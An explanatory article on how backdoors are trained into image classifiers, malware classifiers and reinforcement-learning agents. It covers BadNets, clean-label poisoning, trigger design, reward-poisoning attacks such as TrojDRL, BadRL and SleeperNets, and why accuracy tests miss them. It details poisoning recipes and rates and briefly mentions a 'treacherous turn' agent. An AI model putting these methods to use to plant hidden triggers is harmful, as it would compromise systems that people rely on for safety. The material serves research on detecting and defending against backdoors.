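# Backdoored Classifiers and Reinforcement-Learning Policies: How Hidden Triggers Are Trained In and Why They Are Hard to Find

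## What is a backdoored model, and who could make one?

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model that someone has deliberately made to behave well on almost every input but misbehave when a chosen pattern, event or condition, called the trigger, appears. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes one of the first, a street-sign recogniser that read ordinary stop signs correctly but read a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. Many researchers use "trojan" to mean the same thing as "backdoor".

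A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are thousands to billions of numbers adjusted during training. The weights contain no readable rule such as "if sticker, then speed limit", so a buyer judges the model by how it behaves in tests. Whoever plants a backdoor designs it not to activate during those tests.

### Classifiers and policies

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. The spam filter in an e-mail program is a classifier with two labels. A neural-network classifier computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. It is a function $F_\Theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\Theta$ stands for all the weights.

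A training program sets the model's weights using labelled examples. It runs many inputs through the model, measures the gap between the model's answers and the labels, and adjusts the weights to shrink the total gap. The model can learn to rely on any feature that predicts the label. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, gives the example of a model that may come to rely on grass to identify cows if every cow in its training pictures stands on grass. A backdoor works the same way, except that an attacker supplies the feature.

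A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. A robot vacuum cleaner's policy determines whether it goes forward, turns or returns to its dock. A policy can be trained by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each attempt, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards, without being shown the right action.

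The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), written $M=(S,A,T,R,\gamma)$. For the vacuum cleaner, the states $S$ are the possible combinations of position, battery charge and dirt on the floor, and the actions $A$ are its possible moves. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R$ might give one point for each dirty tile cleaned. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines the present value of future rewards (*UNIDOOR*, 2025). With $\gamma=0.9$, ten points earned three steps from now count as $0.9^3\times 10=7.29$ points now.

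Adding up discounted rewards gives the value of a state under a policy $\pi$:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. A robot vacuum cleaner is in a high-value state when it is beside a dirty carpet, and in a low-value state when its battery is flat and it is far from its dock. The value of an action, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Training pushes a policy towards high-value actions, so an attacker who can change what the agent sees, where its actions lead or what rewards it receives can change which action looks best.

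### A formal definition

Write $\pi$ for a clean policy, meaning one trained without a backdoor, and $\pi^{+}$ for the backdoored one. Let $\delta(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $\pi^{\text{tar}}$ the behaviour that the attacker wants. In this notation the definition that Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, give is a pair of conditions:

$$\pi^{+}(\cdot\mid x)\approx\pi(\cdot\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi^{+}(\cdot\mid\delta(x))\approx\pi^{\text{tar}}(\cdot\mid\delta(x))$$

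A backdoored policy chooses actions with nearly the same probabilities as a clean policy on ordinary inputs, but follows the behaviour chosen by the attacker on inputs that contain the trigger. A backdoored classifier is defined the same way, with label probabilities in place of action probabilities.

The trigger can be almost anything a network can recognise. Gu and colleagues allow any property of the input that a yes-or-no function can detect. Yu and colleagues distinguish instant triggers, such as a three-by-three-pixel patch in the corner of one image, from sequential ones, such as a particular sequence of four moves. The trigger's rarity matters more than its form. IARPA, the agency that ran TrojAI, explains in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that a trigger common in normal use would keep setting off the misbehaviour and make users suspicious. Its example is a system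 that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, with a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

The target behaviour also varies. It is often a single target action or label, written $a^{+}$, but in *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) the attacker only wants performance to fall badly when the trigger is on, whichever actions cause it.

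The strictness of the first condition depends on what $\approx$ compares. The definition above compares actions, but *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) compares values. Its attacker tries to make the average of $|V_{\pi^{+}}(s)-V_{\pi}(s)|$ small in the untampered environment. This is a looser requirement. A vacuum cleaner that always passes the table on the left and one that always passes it on the right may collect the same reward while disagreeing at every step near the table. A backdoored policy can therefore earn as much reward as a clean one and still differ from it in ways that a closer comparison of actions might detect.

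### Why an accuracy test misses it

The attacker wants a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. The attacker also wants to preserve clean performance, so that without the trigger the model does its proper job as well as a model with no backdoor.

Suppose a company orders a street-sign classifier and will accept it if it correctly labels at least 95% of 1,000 held-out photographs, which the company withheld from training. The figures in this example are invented.

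| Test | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary photographs: correct labels | 962 (96.2%) | 960 (96.0%) |
| 200 stop signs with the sticker: read as "speed limit" | 1 (0.5%) | 194 (97%) |

The company does not know that the sticker exists, so it runs only the first test, and both models pass. It can learn nothing from the two-photograph gap between them, because the random choice of 1,000 photographs moves a score near 96% by about 0.6 percentage points either way. Even if one photograph in the set happened to show the sticker, the model's mistake on it would be just one of forty errors. A real backdoor can reduce accuracy by a similarly small amount. Gu and colleagues report a drop of less than 1% on clean street-sign images.

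A larger test set of the same kind would not help much. It would measure clean performance more precisely, which the attacker has taken care to preserve.

Buyers of policies face the same difficulty. They run the agent through its task many times and add up the reward, which again measures only clean performance. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows a small wheeled robot that crosses an intersection safely until the trigger appears, then accelerates into another robot. For an agent with a small set of possible actions, attack success is the probability that it picks the target action $a^{+}$ in a triggered state. When actions are continuous, such as a speed or a steering angle, an exact match is unlikely, so the paper measures how far the chosen action is from the target. Both measures are averaged over all states, including those in which the target action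 is disastrous.

### What is not a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker searches for the alteration after training has finished. Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor is put there by the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs the finished model receives.

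From the outside, a backdoor can be very hard to tell apart from a weakness the model always had. If a small patch makes a model read every stop sign as a speed limit, an inspector can't tell from the patch alone whether someone trained that behaviour in. Reese and colleagues report that this confusion, together with plain misclassification by badly trained models, caused false alarms throughout the TrojAI programme. Its testers responded by training their models to be as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so that a planted trigger would stand out. Part of the difficulty is that "backdoor" refers to how a behaviour got into a model, which an inspector can't observe from the model alone.

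Poisoning is a broader category than backdoors, covering any alteration of training data, observations or rewards that makes a model learn something its owner did not intend. Some poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and NIST observes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the model's answer on only a few inputs chosen in advance, such as a photograph of one particular person. A backdoor lets the attacker change the model's behavior repeatedly by using a trigger, which in the simplest designs works on any input that contains it.

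Malicious code in a model file is a different problem from a backdoor in the model's weights. Microsoft draws this distinction between code and weights in a 2026 account of its research on backdoored language models. Malware hidden in the file or its metadata can run as soon as someone loads the model, and conventional malware scanners are the first line of defence. A backdoor in the weights adds no code, so the program performs its usual multiplications and additions, and the result is wrong only when the trigger is present. Architecture backdoors fall between the two because they hide the trigger mechanism in the model's structure, for instance in an altered version of a standard component.

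### Who could plant one

A hired trainer has the most freedom. Training a large network takes so much computing power that many users hand the job to a cloud service. Gu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the user sends the network's design and receives weights in return. The trainer can add falsely labelled examples, change the settings of the training program or write weights in by hand. The weights must still fit the user's design and reach the required accuracy on test data that the trainer never sees. Someone who publishes a ready-made model in an online repository has similar freedom, but the victim will often train the model further for a new task, and the backdoor has to survive that training.

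An attacker can also supply training data without training the model. The attacker in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) can change a dataset in any way before releasing it, but knows nothing about the model that the victim will train on it. Some suppliers cannot choose the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-analysis service, but antivirus tools assign its label. Publishers sometimes distribute large image collections across many web domains, and Reese and colleagues relay security researchers' warning that whoever buys an expired domain controls what people then download from it. Attackers usually measure how much they alter by the poisoning rate, the share of training examples or time steps changed, and a low rate leaves less for anyone to notice.

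In reinforcement learning, a backdoor could also come from the supplier of the simulator, the artificial world in which an agent practises. Many robotics simulators take in an action and return the next state, while the user's own code works out the reward. A malicious developer can therefore alter what the agent sees and where its actions lead, but cannot read or change the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues adopt this restriction in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) because earlier attacks assumed much more access. The attacker in *SleeperNets*, for instance, has broken into the training machine and rewrites observations and rewards after each practice run. The 2026 paper says that such attacks often require malware with access to the machine's memory.

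Someone who can edit a model's stored weights can add a backdoor without taking part in its training. Many companies keep their models on shared cloud platforms, and Reese and colleagues describe how researchers from the security firm Wiz got through weak isolation on two of them to reach private models or related files. An insider may have several kinds of access, all with valid credentials. Most of the insider cases in the TrojAI report involve stolen trade secrets, and the report describes no known use of hidden triggers outside research.

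### What the defender holds

A defender is in the best position when they hold the training data and control the training. *Decoy Shortcuts* assumes such a defender, who does not know whether the data is poisoned and has no other samples to compare it with. This defender can look for odd examples or change the training procedure to make a trigger harder to learn.

More often the defender has only the finished weights. In *BehaviorGuard*, the defender has downloaded or commissioned a policy and lacks the resources to retrain it. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defence and found that nearly 60% proposed methods for use after training, compared with 33% for use during it. What a defender can do after training depends heavily on whether they also have some trustworthy data. Abad and colleagues call a clean set of held-out examples a standard assumption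 in the literature. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) instead assumes that the defender has the model but no samples, clean or triggered.

The weakest defender can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer of an online service does. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) places a person who downloads a language model from a public repository in this position. Unlike the customer, that person has the model's weights, but usually lacks the training data, an untampered original for comparison and the skill to examine them. Having the weights matters in practice because some scanners, including Microsoft's, need the model files and cannot work through a query interface.

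Researchers disagree about which stage of a model's development defences should focus on. Abad and colleagues argue that the concentration on finished models neglects earlier stages where defence could work better. TrojAI deliberately focused on finished models because organisations often acquire models from outside and know little or nothing about how they were trained. Both can be right, because what a buyer can inspect depends partly on the contract. A buyer who insists on receiving the training data along with the weights can use methods that a buyer with only the weights cannot, although clean data is little assurance if someone edited the weights after training.

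## How is a classifier trained to obey a hidden trigger?

An attacker can train a backdoor into a classifier by adding the trigger to some training images, giving those images the target label, and training the network as usual. Gu and colleagues tried this method in 2017 on handwritten digits and then on road signs. Most later attacks change one part of it.

### The BadNets experiments

The digit experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, which an ordinary network classifies with 99.5% accuracy. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels there. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in the original images, so that no unmodified digit could set off the backdoor. They then copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, relabelled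 them and mixed them in with the originals.

In one version, the trigger made the network label one particular digit as another. Gu and colleagues trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs. With the single-pixel trigger, each network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the trigger made the network add one to every digit's label, so that it labeled a 3 as a 4. That network made fewer mistakes on ordinary digits than the clean one (0.48% against 0.50%) and gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered images.

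Road signs are harder to classify because the network must first find the sign in a photograph taken from a car. The dataset had 8,612 images of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Network | All ordinary signs: accuracy | Ordinary speed-limit signs: accuracy | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
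|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The backdoors affected some classes more than others, which the average accuracies don't show. All three backdoored networks got worse at recognizing speed-limit signs, the class that the attacker had padded with altered stop signs, and the bomb network's accuracy on them fell by 12 points. A buyer who checked accuracy class by class would have had reason to be suspicious, though a drop like that can also have an innocent cause. Gu and colleagues stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

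They then tested whether the backdoor would survive retraining. In this experiment, a user downloads the backdoored US network to build a classifier for Swedish signs. The user keeps the early layers, which detect shapes and textures, and retrains the final layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs in five new classes. The resulting network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than one built from a clean US network (72.7%). When the signs carried the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network built from the clean one.

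The Swedish network still responded to the sticker, but the attacker could no longer choose its answer, because the new final layers had no "speed limit" output. In both the US network and the Swedish network built from it, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last retained layer that fired only when the sticker was present. When they multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 before releasing the US network, the Swedish network's accuracy on signs with the sticker fell to 45.1%. Its accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%, which would make the tampering easier to notice.

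### Two aims in one loss

The gap between the model's answers and the labels, which training shrinks, is called the loss. Let $\ell(F_\Theta(x),y)$ be the loss on one example. A common choice is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the label $y$. If a share $\rho$ of the training examples carry the trigger, the average loss splits into two terms:

$$J(\Theta)=(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\ell(F_\Theta(x),\,y)\big]+\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{triggered}}\big[\ell(F_\Theta(\delta(x)),\,y^{+})\big]$$

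Here $\delta(x)$ is again the triggered input, $y^{+}$ is the target label and $\rho$ is the poisoning rate. An attacker who adds one altered copy for every ten originals gets $\rho=1/11$, or about 9%. The training program needs no changes, because it minimises the average loss over whatever examples it receives, including the altered copies that teach the backdoor.

A very small $\rho$ can be enough. As a hypothetical example, suppose that $\rho$ is 0.15% and that the network already gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on ordinary images. It has not yet learned the trigger, so it gives the target label a probability of only 0.01 on triggered images. Each ordinary image then contributes $-\ln 0.99\approx 0.01$ to the loss before weighting, and each triggered image contributes $-\ln 0.01\approx 4.6$. After weighting, the clean term is about 0.010 and the triggered term about 0.007,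 so 0.15% of the images account for two-fifths of the loss. The network can remove nearly all of the triggered term by linking one conspicuous feature to one label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, make the same point about training in general, that each update gives more weight to examples the model currently gets wrong. When they repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, about 75 altered images (0.15%) were enough.

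The two terms conflict only if the network can't tell $x$ from $\delta(x)$. Gu and colleagues picture two networks side by side, one classifying the digit and the other detecting the trigger, with a final step that chooses between their outputs. An attacker who has to keep to the buyer's design can't add the extra network, but training can find weights that make a single network do both jobs. For example, a filter that responds only to a bright bottom right corner outputs nothing on ordinary digits, because their corners are dark, so later layers can use its signal to force the target label without affecting the clean term. Gu and colleagues found filters of this kind in the first layer of their digit networks. They found none in the first layer of their road-sign networks, perhaps because signs and stickers appear in the images at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build its detector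 over several layers.

A backdoor fits more easily when the main task uses less of the network. A large network trained on an easy task has many spare weights, and Reese and colleagues explain that a backdoor can spread thinly through them with little effect on performance on ordinary inputs. A hard task that uses the whole network leaves less room, so the backdoor's traces in the weights are easier to detect. Even in the digit experiment, errors on ordinary images increased as the share of triggered images rose, while errors on triggered images fell.

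### When every label is correct

Anyone who inspects the data can expose the basic recipe, because a frog labelled "bird" is plainly wrong, with or without a pattern in its corner. Turner and colleagues tried a simple check on a training set with 100 such images among 50,000. They trained a small classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank all 50,000 by how badly the label fitted the picture. The 300 worst included about 20 of the poisoned images, enough to alert anyone who looks through them.

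Clean-label poisoning alters only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct. Simply stamping the trigger on ordinary bird images labelled "bird" hardly works. Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the images in a class, 1,250 in all, and repeated the test for each of the ten classes. Attack success exceeded 50% for only one class. The network can already recognise a bird by its shape, so the loss on the stamped images is small even if the network ignores the trigger, and training gives it little pressure to learn the trigger.

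Turner and colleagues solved this by making the birds harder to recognise. One method uses an image-generating network to blend each picture part of the way towards another class. A more effective one adds a small adversarial perturbation, calculated on a separate model, that pushes the picture away from its correct label. A person still sees a bird, but the network can't easily learn from its shape, so it relies on the trigger. With 75 such images, the perturbation method exceeded 50% attack success for half of the classes, with no apparent effect on ordinary accuracy. They also checked that the network was relying on the trigger. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned training images, the network's loss on those images stayed high throughout training, although it classified ordinary test images well.

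The trigger can be faint during training. In another test, the attacker shifted the corner pixels of the training images by only 16 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, then used the trigger at full strength afterwards. This took about 300 altered images rather than 75, but wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one succeeded almost always. Training programs often flip and crop images at random, which made a trigger in a single corner nearly useless. Once the trigger was copied into all four corners, the attack worked better with flipping and cropping than without.

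Some clean-label attacks keep the trigger out of the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the Hidden Trigger attack, which makes small changes to natural photographs of the target class until the features that a network computes from them resemble those of images containing the trigger. Someone inspecting the data finds correct labels and no repeated mark. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues conclude in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) that checking labels is not enough, so defences against such attacks have to look for anomalies in the network's internal features or in how training proceeds.

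An attacker can also poison the training data without altering any images. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), the attacker changes only the labels of selected images, and a separate function adds a trigger once the model is in use. Searching the training images for tampering finds nothing, but a label check could still catch the wrong labels.

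### A worked case: PDF malware

Clean labels matter most when an attacker cannot control the labels, as on the malware-analysis services that supply security companies with training files. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker could use such a service. The attacker submits harmless files containing a hidden mark, and antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. A classifier trained on these files learns to treat the mark as a sign of safety. The attacker later puts the same mark in malware so that the classifier will judge it harmless.

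The testers of the TrojAI programme built a set of PDF classifiers this way. According to Reese and colleagues, the testers started with 9,000 harmless PDF files and 10,982 malicious ones. A program reduced each file to 135 numbers, or features, such as its page count and how many JavaScript objects it contained. Small neural networks of two to seven layers then learned to tell harmless files from malicious ones using only those numbers.

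To design a trigger, the testers trained a clean model and applied SHAP, a method that divides a model's score for a file into a contribution from each feature. They chose 3 to 30 of the most influential features and fixed each at its most common or rarest value in the dataset. An invented example is "exactly nine pages, two JavaScript objects and four fonts". They gave these values to some of the harmless files, left every label unchanged, and trained a new model on the result.

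Not every list of 135 numbers describes a PDF that could exist. The testers used a tool called Mimicus to check that they could turn each altered list back into a valid document, and discarded those that failed. For related models that classify network traffic, they allowed changes only to a packet's payload, so that its headers stayed valid.

Correctly labelled poison works with ordinary PDFs, although it fails with ordinary birds. Severi and colleagues attribute this to the attacker choosing features that strongly influence the decision. The attacker can also choose values for those features that few other files share, or that the model doesn't strongly associate with either class. A fairly small cluster of marked harmless files can then move the boundary between "harmless" and "malicious".

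Their own PDF experiment used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With 1.5% of the training set poisoned, the forest recognised on average only 21% of the marked malware that a clean version had caught. At lower poisoning rates, the results varied widely from run to run.

The attack is much less effective when the marked files must still work. On a set of 600,000 Windows programs described by 2,351 features each, a trigger that could use any eight features cut detection of marked malware to below 3% at a 1% poisoning rate. Severi and colleagues then limited the trigger to the 17 features that their tool could change in a real program, and the best attack on the same classifier left detection at 56%. When they ran a sample of the marked malware in a test environment, only 61–66% of the files still worked as malware.

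Filtering the training data had mixed results. A method that looks for unusual points, applied to the 32 most important features, removed all 6,000 poisoned files from that 17-feature attack and brought detection back to 99%, but it also removed about 11,500 harmless files. Against a stealthier trigger, made of values that often occur together in harmless files, it removed only 204 of the 6,000. Under realistic limits, this trigger was the hardest to filter out but also the least useful to the attacker, because the classifier poisoned with it still caught 83% of marked malware with no defence.

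### Kinds of trigger

An image trigger can take many forms, and each removes something a defender might otherwise rely on. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts 20 known attacks by what they change and how to measure the change. A patch changes a few pixels by any amount, while a nearly invisible pattern may change every pixel slightly. A colour filter shifts an image's style, measured by the average and spread of its pixel values.

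The patch is the easiest trigger for a defender to search for, because it is compact and looks the same each time. One example from Tao and colleagues covers 4.6% of the image, or about 48 by 48 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A scanner can look for the smallest region that forces every image into one label, and Abbasi and colleagues report that such tools work well on reusable patches. Clean models can have such patches too. In a clean model from an official website, Tao and colleagues found a patch covering 0.9% of the image that made the model give about 94% of 50,000 test photographs the same wrong label.

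A whole-image filter, such as a sepia tint, leaves no small region to find. Reese and colleagues say that the TrojAI testers used such filters because many detectors assumed a compact trigger. Other attacks bend the image slightly or lay a faint second picture over it. Some hide a trigger that appears only after the image is resized, a routine step before training, so a person looking at the full-size picture sees nothing wrong. However, Abbasi and colleagues note that fainter triggers often fail when the image is heavily processed or captured by a real camera.

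Meaningful objects make good triggers because they look natural. Researchers have used spectacle frames to fool face recognition, and a filter that searches for strange pixels is unlikely to flag them. However, whether the trigger works depends on where the object sits and on the angle and quality of the photograph. Another approach uses a generator to make a new trigger for every image, which defeats scanners that assume all triggered images share a single pattern.

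Other triggers work only under certain conditions. Reese and colleagues describe a patch that changes the answer on one class of object and does nothing on the rest. To train this behaviour, the testers also put the patch on images of other classes and kept those labels correct. This adds a third term to the loss, which penalises the network for reacting to the patch alone, so it must learn the combination of patch and class. A defender who tries the right patch on the wrong objects sees normal behaviour. With ten classes there are ten possible target labels, but 90 pairs of original class and target. The testers made other triggers depend on place, such as the bottom left of an object, or on colour, so that a polygon worked only if it was red. Some models contained up to four triggers.

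Object detectors give an attacker more to manipulate, because they draw a box around each object in a scene as well as naming it. The attacker can poison the boxes in the training data instead of the labels. In one TrojAI example, the detector finds every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it. Other triggers make the detector add a box where there is no object, move a box off its object or change the object's label. The effect can cover one marked object or every object of that class. A missing zebra is harder to notice than a wrong label, because detectors without a backdoor also miss objects. Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences designed for whole-image classifiers do not automatically work on detectors.

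### How few examples are enough

In the 2017 digit experiment, Gu and colleagues found that the attack worked even when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. Later attacks have needed far less poisoned data. *Narcissus* (2022) presented a clean-label attack that altered at most 0.05% of the training data and required only some typical examples of the target class. None of the defences it tested fully stopped the attack.

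The best clean-label attacks are no longer weak, though typical ones may be. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) described clean-label attacks as needing more poisoned data and succeeding less often, and *HalluProbe* (2026) still calls them generally weaker than attacks with false labels. But *Checkerboard* (2026), which calculates its trigger from a formula without training any model of the attacker's own, reached an attack success rate of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10. It used 20 correctly labelled images, 0.04% of the training set, and changed no pixel by more than 10 steps out of 255. On a 100-class selection from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it exceeded 83% with 520 images (0.4%) and somewhat bigger pixel changes.

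Spot checks offer little protection at these rates. An inspector who examines 1,000 random images from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 has about a two-in-three chance ($0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$) of drawing none of the 20 poisoned ones. Any poisoned image the inspector does draw is a correctly labelled picture with a faint texture.

In theory, one poisoned example can be enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves this for linear models, which weigh and add up their inputs, and for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. An earlier guarantee limits a poisoned model's error on triggered inputs to roughly $L/\rho$, where $L$ is the loss on the poisoned training data and $\rho$ is the fraction of that data that is poisoned. With one poisoned example among 50,000, the loss is multiplied by 50,000, so even a tiny loss makes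 the limit too loose to guarantee anything. Earlier experiments had already shown that a single poisoned document was enough to put a backdoor in a model that retrieves documents.

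## How is a reinforcement-learning policy trained to obey a hidden trigger?

An attacker can poison a classifier by changing labels, but reinforcement learning trains on rewards instead. To get the agent to take the target action, the attacker has to make that action appear to lead to more reward than the alternatives.

A reinforcement-learning agent also usually generates its training data by acting in its environment. Reese and colleagues contrast this with a fixed dataset, which an attacker can alter before training begins. When the agent generates the data, the attacker has to keep poisoning it during training, and every change in the policy alters which situations the agent meets next.

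A policy's actions also affect its later inputs and rewards, unlike a classifier's predictions. A robot that accelerates at the wrong moment may crash and lose all the reward it would have earned in the rest of the run. Training counts that lost reward against the action, so the more harmful the target action is, the harder it is to train in. Most published attacks try to make up for the lost reward by tampering with the rewards the agent receives.

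### A fixed payment for the target action

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents that learned to play Atari games from screen images. At regular intervals during training, they stamped a three-by-three-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. They then set the agent's reward to +1 if it took the target action and −1 if it did anything else. They did not change the rewards for other steps.

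The penalty matters because of the way these agents learn. Their training method, called actor-critic, uses one network as the policy and another to estimate the value $V(s)$ of each state. The policy shifts towards actions with a high advantage, meaning actions that are better than the average action in that state:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

When the patch is present, a reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for every other action gives the target action a large advantage. If every action received +1, the second network would assign the state a high value, and no action would have an advantage over the others.

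Kiourti and colleagues tested a strong attacker, such as a company hired to train the agent, and a weak one who supplies only the environment. The weak attacker changes only observations and rewards, and has to wait for the agent to try the target action on its own. The strong attacker also overrides the agent's choices, forcing the target action in half of the triggered steps and some other action in the rest. Both attacks worked, and on six games (Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber) the agents took the target action 99–100% of the time when the patch was on the screen. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, could be enough.

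In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. Kiourti and colleagues counted how many consecutive screens with the patch it took for the agent to lose a life. A clean agent lasted 723 screens on average, but the backdoored agents lasted only 24 (strong attacker) and 26 (weak attacker). The ball returns to the paddle about every 20 screens, so a backdoored agent typically missed one of the first balls. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 660 and 621 screens and the clean one 613, a small difference given how much single games varied.

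An untargeted version of the attack forced a random action whenever the patch appeared and gave a reward of +1 for it. This version was about as destructive as the targeted one, at 20 screens, but needed more poisoned states.

The testers in the TrojAI programme considered making backdoored agents of this kind. Reese and colleagues explain that the Atari attack was too similar to the image backdoors the testers already had, so the testers built simpler tasks with triggers that were not images. They then tried training several agents together, and producing a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until it is in a position to misbehave. Both efforts had mixed results.

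Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, argued that poisoning at regular intervals wastes effort. The opening screen of a Breakout game, for example, has little bearing on whether the player eventually fails. They measured how much harm the target action would do in each state:

$$\text{attack value}(s)=Q^{*}(s,a^{*})-Q^{*}(s,a^{+})$$

$Q^{*}$ is the value of an action if the agent plays perfectly afterwards, and $a^{*}$ is the best action. The attacker adds the trigger only in states whose attack value is among the highest seen so far. Cui and colleagues also tuned the trigger's appearance so that learning it required weight changes similar to those for learning the game, which makes further training on ordinary screens less likely to erase the backdoor.

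With these changes, BadRL poisoned only 0.002–0.003% of training steps, about a tenth of the rate in *TrojDRL*, and reached 100% attack success on Pong, Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders. In the same comparison, the TrojDRL attack reached 99% on Pong but only 16–35% on the other three. Once the BadRL agents were in use, triggers in only 0.5–4.9% of states cut their scores by 76–100%. Without triggers, the agents kept at least 94% of a normal agent's score.

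The attacker needs access to a simulator of the clean task to estimate $Q^{*}$. Cui and colleagues suggest that someone attacking a self-driving car could collect data by driving in similar areas. Rathbun and colleagues, in *SleeperNets*, consider this access unlikely when the victim trains on a proprietary task.

### Why a fixed payment can fail

In some Atari games, a poor action often does little harm. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without penalty, so a small reward is enough to make the policy prefer standing still. The *SleeperNets* paper uses two very small decision processes to show what can go wrong when actions matter more.

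Suppose that an agent sees the trigger and has two possible actions. The target action ends the episode. The other action leads to a state called Survive, which pays 1 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, Survive is worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. The attacker pays +1 for the target action and −1 for the other one, which gives these returns:

$$\text{target action: } 1+0.9\times 0=1\qquad\qquad \text{other action: } -1+0.9\times 10=8$$

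The attacker's penalty is too small compared with future rewards worth 9, so the agent does better by ignoring the trigger and does not learn the backdoor.

The attacker could use larger rewards. With rewards of $\pm c$, the target action has the higher value if $c>-c+9$, so any $c$ above 4.5 is enough here. But the $c$ needed depends on how much future reward the agent loses by taking the target action, which varies across states and tasks. That loss is largest in the states where BadRL concentrates its poison, because the attack value measures it.

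Rathbun and colleagues prove that for every fixed payment there is a process that defeats it. Let Survive pay $c$ per step instead of 1. The target action then returns $c$, and the other action returns

$$-c+\gamma c+\gamma^2 c+\dots=-c+\frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$$

The size of $c$ no longer matters, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. With the usual discounting, the target action loses whenever $\gamma$ is above 2/3. The paper gives 1/2 because its sum counts the first reward in Survive at full value. Poisoning more often does not help either, since the poisoning rate is not in the comparison.

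The second process concerns stealth. An agent at Start can reach the finish by a fast path with one stop on the way or a slow path with two. The finish pays $c$, so without any poisoning the fast path is better, because the reward arrives sooner. Now the attacker adds the trigger to a share $\beta$ of the states and pays $c$ for the target action there. An agent that has learned the backdoor collects this payment whenever it meets the trigger, and the slow path gives it one more chance to do so:

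$$\text{fast: } \gamma\beta c+\gamma^2 c\qquad\qquad \text{slow: } \gamma\beta c+\gamma^2\beta c+\gamma^3 c$$

The slow path has the higher return if $\gamma>1-\beta$. For example, with $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=0.2$ and $c=1$, the fast path returns 0.99 and the slow path returns 1.07. The agent then learns to take the slow path even when no trigger is present, and its owner may notice.

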